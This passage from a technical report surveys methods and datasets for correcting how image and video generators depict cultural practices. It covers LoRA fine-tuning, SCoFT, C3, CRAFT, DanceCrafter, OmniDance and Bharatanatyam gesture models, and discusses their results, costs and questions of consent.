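Work on three-dimensional movement also supports the idea. *MOST* (2025) uses retrieved movement clips to handle rare descriptions, and *VimoRAG* (2025) reports substantial gains from retrieved videos of people when a request differs from the training data. Both generate only body movement, without clothes, objects or a setting. None of these studies had people from the relevant culture judge whether a supplied skeleton or movement corrected the generator's depiction of a practice.

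### Which errors each method can repair

The methods act at different stages, so the best choice depends on what is wrong. The entries below are expectations for the Nias jump, not test results:

| Method | What it changes | What it might repair | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or automatic refinement | The prompt | A missing stepping stone | A posture the model never learned |
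| Neuron amplification | The encoded prompt | A weak regional style | Anything the prompt does not activate |
| Reference photograph | An extra input to the image network | The shape of the stone, the clothes | The take-off, if the photograph shows the flight |
| Skeleton | The position of the body | The bent posture in mid-air | Contact with the stone |
| Movement from a real video | The movement over time | The order of run, push, flight and landing | The stone and clothes, if the model doesn't know them |
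| Editing | The finished picture | A saddle on the stone | The jump itself |

A prompt's wording can get a model to use and combine what it has learned. This may help a lot with the stone jump but is less promising for a dance like *eskista*.

A direct test would give the same generator a full description of each practice, with and without a skeleton or clip from a real performance. People who know the practice would then judge only the action. If the generator got the action right only with the skeleton or clip, better wording would probably not be enough.

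## Corrections made by further training

A developer can change what a finished generator has learned by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of captioned examples. A longer prompt or a reference photograph doesn't change the model, so the user has to supply the correction again for every picture.

Developers often leave the original network alone and train a small addition to it, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If $W$ is one of the network's matrices, the adapted version uses

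$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, but with a width of 64 the developer adjusts only 128,000. The addition is a separate file, which people can share, switch off or delete.

### The risks of a small dataset

The most obvious risk is that the generator memorises the examples. If only one training picture fits a caption, the average the generator learns to predict is that picture, and the generator may reproduce it down to the pose and background.

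Further training can also make a model lose other abilities, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on images of Korean houses may change how it depicts houses from other places, and a developer who tests only Korean prompts won't notice.

A small dataset can also replace one stereotype with another. If the contributors choose mostly images of festivals and people in their best clothes, the generator learns a new kind of exaggerated costume. If the contributors all live in cities, the generator may stop depicting village life.

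### SCoFT and its community dataset

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now a very old model. In each of five countries, they asked at least five people who had lived there for five years or more to choose 20 to 30 pictures from web searches or their own albums and write captions. The dataset, CCUB, has 134 pictures for Mexico, 140 for Nigeria, 148 for India, 162 for South Korea and 189 for China. Only 8 to 19 pictures per country show religion and festivals, so a particular ritual is unlikely to appear even once.

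To discourage the generator from memorising its training pictures, the researchers had a model write plain captions for the same pictures. They then penalised the generator if its predictions for a contributor's detailed caption differed much from its predictions for the plain captions. One measure of similarity to the training pictures fell from 0.591 to 0.550, and variety rose from 0.302 to 0.356. These changes are modest. The penalty may also make depictions of rare practices worse, since it weakens the effect of details, such as names, that only the contributors knew.

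SCoFT (self-contrastive fine-tuning) uses the generator's own biased pictures as examples of what to avoid. For each real photograph, the original Stable Diffusion makes five pictures from a plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". A depth map of the photograph keeps the pose and composition the same, so the pictures differ from it mainly in clothes, buildings and objects.

The model in training then produces its own picture $\hat{x}$. A recognition network measures the distance $d$ from this picture to the real photograph $x^+$ and to a biased picture $x^-$. The training error is

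$$L = \max\big(d(\hat{x}, x^+) - \lambda\, d(\hat{x}, x^-) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight and $m$ is a safety margin. Take $\lambda = 1$, $m = 0.1$ and two invented distances, 0.5 to the photograph and 0.3 to the biased picture. The error is 0.3. If training reverses the two distances, the error falls to zero.

Keeping the layout fixed makes sense for architecture and dress, but it is a drawback for actions. For example, if a generator usually shows the Nias jumper standing on the stone, the negative examples would not contain this mistake, because they would copy the leap from the photograph.

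Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked sets of four pictures, one from each version of the model, from 1 (best) to 4. They did this separately for the match with the description, cultural representation, stereotypes and offensiveness:

| Version | Average rank across the four questions |
|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 2.98 to 3.09 |
| Fine-tuned, with the memorising penalty | 2.56 to 2.66 |
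| Also compared with real photographs by the recognition network | 2.30 to 2.35 |
| Full SCoFT, with biased pictures as negative examples | 1.78 to 1.91 |

The consensus ranking in China, South Korea, Mexico and Nigeria matched the order of the table, with full SCoFT best. In India, the version without negative examples came first, although full SCoFT came first under a second statistical method. The country results are only rank orders, so they don't show whether SCoFT helped more for Nigeria than for China.

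The ranks also don't show whether the best of the four pictures was correct. The survey can't separate the effect of the new pictures from that of the penalty, because it included no version with the new pictures but not the penalty.

Automatic measures suggest that fine-tuning slightly reduced the model's general ability. The distance between generated pictures and ordinary photographs rose from 4.40 to 4.82, while the distance to the CCUB test pictures fell from 30.4 to 19.6. Liu and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning tended to modernise the pictures, which they count as a reduction in stereotypes. That may be right, but a generator that always showed Nigeria as modern would still be showing one default version of the country.

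In later work, Shi and colleagues trained only a single layer of the model, and a Russian team collected more than a thousand times as many pictures as CCUB has for any one country.

### Selecting pictures from the web: C3

A developer can also search existing web collections for suitable pictures. In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with 143 million pictures with Chinese captions, translated the captions by machine and kept 300,000 picture-caption pairs, or about 0.2%.

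Their selection score adds up three kinds of agreement:

$$A = A_{S\text{-}T} + A_{I\text{-}T} + A_{O\text{-}T}$$

The first term compares the original caption with its translation, and the second compares the picture with the translation. For the third, a program detects objects in the picture and looks for the closest match to each one in the translated caption. If it finds a teapot and cups but the caption mentions only a quiet afternoon, the third term is low. The full score correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the captions (0.21), though more strongly than it did without the third term (0.12).

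The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on different selections and tested it on C3, a set of 500 prompts that GPT-4 wrote about Chinese scenes. People rated the pictures from 1 to 5:

| Training pictures added | Cultural appropriateness | Objects present | Objects in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.50 |
| 300,000 at random | 4.22 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| 300,000 chosen by CLIP | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.54 |
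| 300,000 chosen by the full score | 4.71 | 4.74 | 4.65 |

Training on randomly chosen Chinese pictures produced more than half of the total gain in cultural appropriateness. This suggests that for a well-documented culture, adding more of its pictures helps a lot, and selecting them carefully helps further.

The method is less promising for a practice like stone jumping because, like a CLIP filter, it could reject a caption that gives only the name *fahombo*, which resembles neither "person" nor "stone". Later benchmarks, such as CULTIVate, cover many more countries than C3 and test named practices, which C3 mostly doesn't.

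### CRAFT and Russian culture

In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Kandinsky 3.1, an image generator from the Russian company Sber. They listed about 8,000 items in 17 categories, including holidays, cartoons, food and trees, and collected about 200,000 pictures from the web.

People wrote all the captions. The team had tried a captioning model, but it often made factual errors and left out names. For example, it described Yuri Pimenov's painting *New Moscow* at length without giving the title or the painter. Correcting such a caption took 5.23 minutes on average, while writing a new one took 4.52 minutes. Writing 200,000 captions at that speed takes about 15,000 hours, not counting review.

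Twelve people compared pictures for 120 prompts about Russian culture. Kandinsky 3.1 clearly beat Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL and the earlier Kandinsky 2.2, and did about as well as DALL·E 3. But these models differ in many ways besides their knowledge of Russia. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would isolate the effect of the new data, but the paper offers only example pictures for that comparison. CRAFT is therefore better evidence of what such a dataset costs than of how much it helps.

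The fine-tuned model still had trouble with items that had few good pictures. The collection averages 25 pictures per item, but for some old films and cartoons almost everything online is a copy of the same few frames. Translation caused other errors. The Russian word for "cosmonaut" often became "astronaut" in the English captions, and the model drew most of the cosmonauts with American flags.

The selection rules could create new problems too. They allowed pictures with elements of other post-Soviet cultures, which might teach the model to blend Russian culture with those of neighbouring countries. They also excluded pictures that looked homemade, although family snapshots may be the only record of a village custom. The team followed CRAFT with RusCode (2025), a benchmark of how well generators depict Russian culture.

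### What data would teach an action

None of these three datasets contains video. To teach a video generator the stone jump, a dataset would need footage of whole jumps, from the start of the run to the landing, by several jumpers and from several angles. The captions would need to name the jump and describe each phase. Some labelled failures, such as jumps in which the foot brushes the stone, would probably also help.

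General movement data helps only to a limited extent. *OpenT2M* (2026) provides more than 2,800 hours of human movement and attributes models' poor results on unfamiliar descriptions to the small size and limited variety of earlier datasets. *Towards Robust and Controllable Text-to-Motion via Masked Autoregressive Diffusion* (2025) uses 1,032 kung fu sequences as a hard test because their complex, stylised movements are unlike the training data.

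### DanceCrafter and OmniDance

DanceCrafter, a dance system by Yuan and colleagues, is built on 41 hours of movement divided into over 20,000 segments. Some of the movement came from motion-capture recordings, and the team selected the rest from about 100 hours of internet and dance-academy video. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions, following expert guidelines. Experts then checked 30 segments from each of 100 batches, and the team redid any batch in which the experts accepted fewer than 95% of the segments they checked.

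The detailed descriptions clearly helped. When the same model was trained on a smaller subset with ordinary short captions instead, a measure of distance from real dance rose from 0.70 to 2.11. Leaving out only the words about force and speed raised it to 1.03.

DanceCrafter covers some traditional forms. Besides Yangge, it includes Dunhuang and Han-Tang, stage styles that twentieth-century choreographers reconstructed from murals and other historical sources. It also includes ballet, breaking and contemporary dance. But the filters removed every clip with more than one person, so a model can't learn from the dataset how dancers in a group relate to each other.

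The results don't carry over directly to general video generators, because the model that makes the video, Wan-Animate, only follows DanceCrafter's skeleton and doesn't learn the dance. The 1,100 test sequences also came from the same sources as the training data, and the 20 people in the user study rated dances for only three prompts.

In *OmniDance*, published in June 2026, Yang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.2, a general video generator. They collected public videos from about 500 dance creators, each with more than 50,000 followers, on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. They cut the videos into 630,000 five-second clips and kept about 300,000, or over 400 hours. The system can follow text, music or both.

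When Wan2.2 was given text and a starting picture, one measure of distance from real dance movement fell from 19.15 to 13.55 after fine-tuning. A score for agreement between text and video rose only from 12.11 to 12.53. Training on a few hundred hours of clips can therefore make a general video generator produce more convincing dance, at least by automatic measures. The 100 test clips were a random sample from the same collection as the training clips, so the training data may include the same dancers and even other parts of the same routines. All of the tests involved dance, so they don't show whether Wan2.2 got worse at anything else.

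The collection spans more than 30 genres, of which Yang and colleagues name popping, hip-hop and jazz funk. Their filters favour popular soloists and remove group dances and clips that seem static. A funeral dance with slow steps and many participants would fail several of these filters. OmniDance is good evidence for the method but is of little use for village traditions.

### Work on single traditions

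Datasets that cover a single tradition are smaller but far more exact. The training set in *Generating Key Postures of Bharatanatyam Adavus with Pose Estimation* comes from 1,276 videos of ten dancers. Penalising errors in the dancer's joints during training reduced the measured distance between generated and real pictures from 21.88 to 19.32, a modest gain.

Hands are harder. Kamble, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *MudraGen*, use 13,035 pictures of 21 two-handed Bharatanatyam gestures, all performed by trained dancers. English descriptions are a poor guide to these gestures. People call both *anjali* and *kapotham* "prayer hands", but the palms meet fully in *anjali* and enclose a hollow in *kapotham*. The model therefore receives a label for each gesture instead of a text. One of its training errors compares the offset between the hands with the correct offset:

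$$L_{\text{offset}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\lVert (\hat{r}_i - \hat{l}_i) - (r_i - l_i) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $r_i$ and $l_i$ are the positions of joint $i$ in the right and left hands, hats mark positions in the generated picture, and $K$ is the number of joints per hand. Unlike ordinary training, a term like this addresses contact directly. Kamble and colleagues report more realistic and anatomically correct gestures than earlier methods, but they kept no separate test set. Both Bharatanatyam models make pictures only 128 pixels wide and respond only to their fixed labels, so neither could put a dancer in a temple on request.

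Martial arts data exists mostly for purposes other than correcting image and video generators. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) turns 197 training videos of national-level athletes into movements for humanoid robots. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) lists a set of 180 tai chi videos from YouTube that researchers use to test motion transfer and video generation. Neither paper tested whether a general generator could learn a named form from these clips.

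### Who owns the data and who consents

A photographer usually owns the copyright in a picture, but the person in it may never have agreed to its use as training data, and neither of them necessarily has authority over the cultural practice it shows. Collecting data through a community solves only some of these problems. CCUB's contributors belong to the cultures shown, but many of their pictures came from Google searches. The team shares links instead of pictures, states that it doesn't own the copyright, and acknowledges that its method doesn't address the nonconsensual use of images in Stable Diffusion's original training.

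OmniDance raises the question more sharply, because its data consists of performances by identifiable people. Yang and colleagues describe their quality filters in detail but don't mention getting the creators' agreement. *KungfuAthleteBot* is more careful, releasing only the reconstructed movement and withholding the original videos because people in them are identifiable. That protects faces, but the custodians of a restricted dance may want to protect the movement itself.

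Consent is also hard to withdraw, because deleting a clip from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A separate LoRA file is easier to control, since a community could license it on its own terms or take it down, although copies might survive. People in southern Nias could, for example, film their own jumpers, write the captions and decide who may use the resulting file. None of the datasets described here works this way.

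### Training practice by practice

Computing power is not the main obstacle for still images. SCoFT needed about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor per country. At that rate, 5,000 practices would take 12,500 processor hours, about five and a half times what OmniDance used, though current generators are larger and would need more. With 150 pictures per practice and CRAFT's captioning speed, the captions would take

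$$5{,}000 \times 150 \times 4.52 \text{ minutes} \approx 56{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

This is roughly 31 years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could easily pay for. Depictions of the rarest practices would probably improve most from a few hundred extra pictures, because quality tends to rise with each tenfold increase in the number of pictures.

Finding people who know each practice would be much harder. A company can't hire one team to caption 5,000 traditions, and people from the same country may not know each other's customs. Video adds to the work, since even one hour per practice would total 5,000 hours, more than 12 times OmniDance's collection.

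With thousands of separate LoRA files, the system would have to identify from the prompt which one to load, and a misspelt or ambiguous name could make it load the wrong one. Each file also works only with the generator it modifies, so developers would have to train the files again for each new model, though they could reuse the pictures, clips and captions.

Training one model on many practices together avoids having to choose a file, and learning one practice might help the model depict others with similar movements. CRAFT came closest to this with its 8,000 items, most of them things or characters, but it still failed on some of the rare ones. Nobody has yet trained a model this way on thousands of actions.
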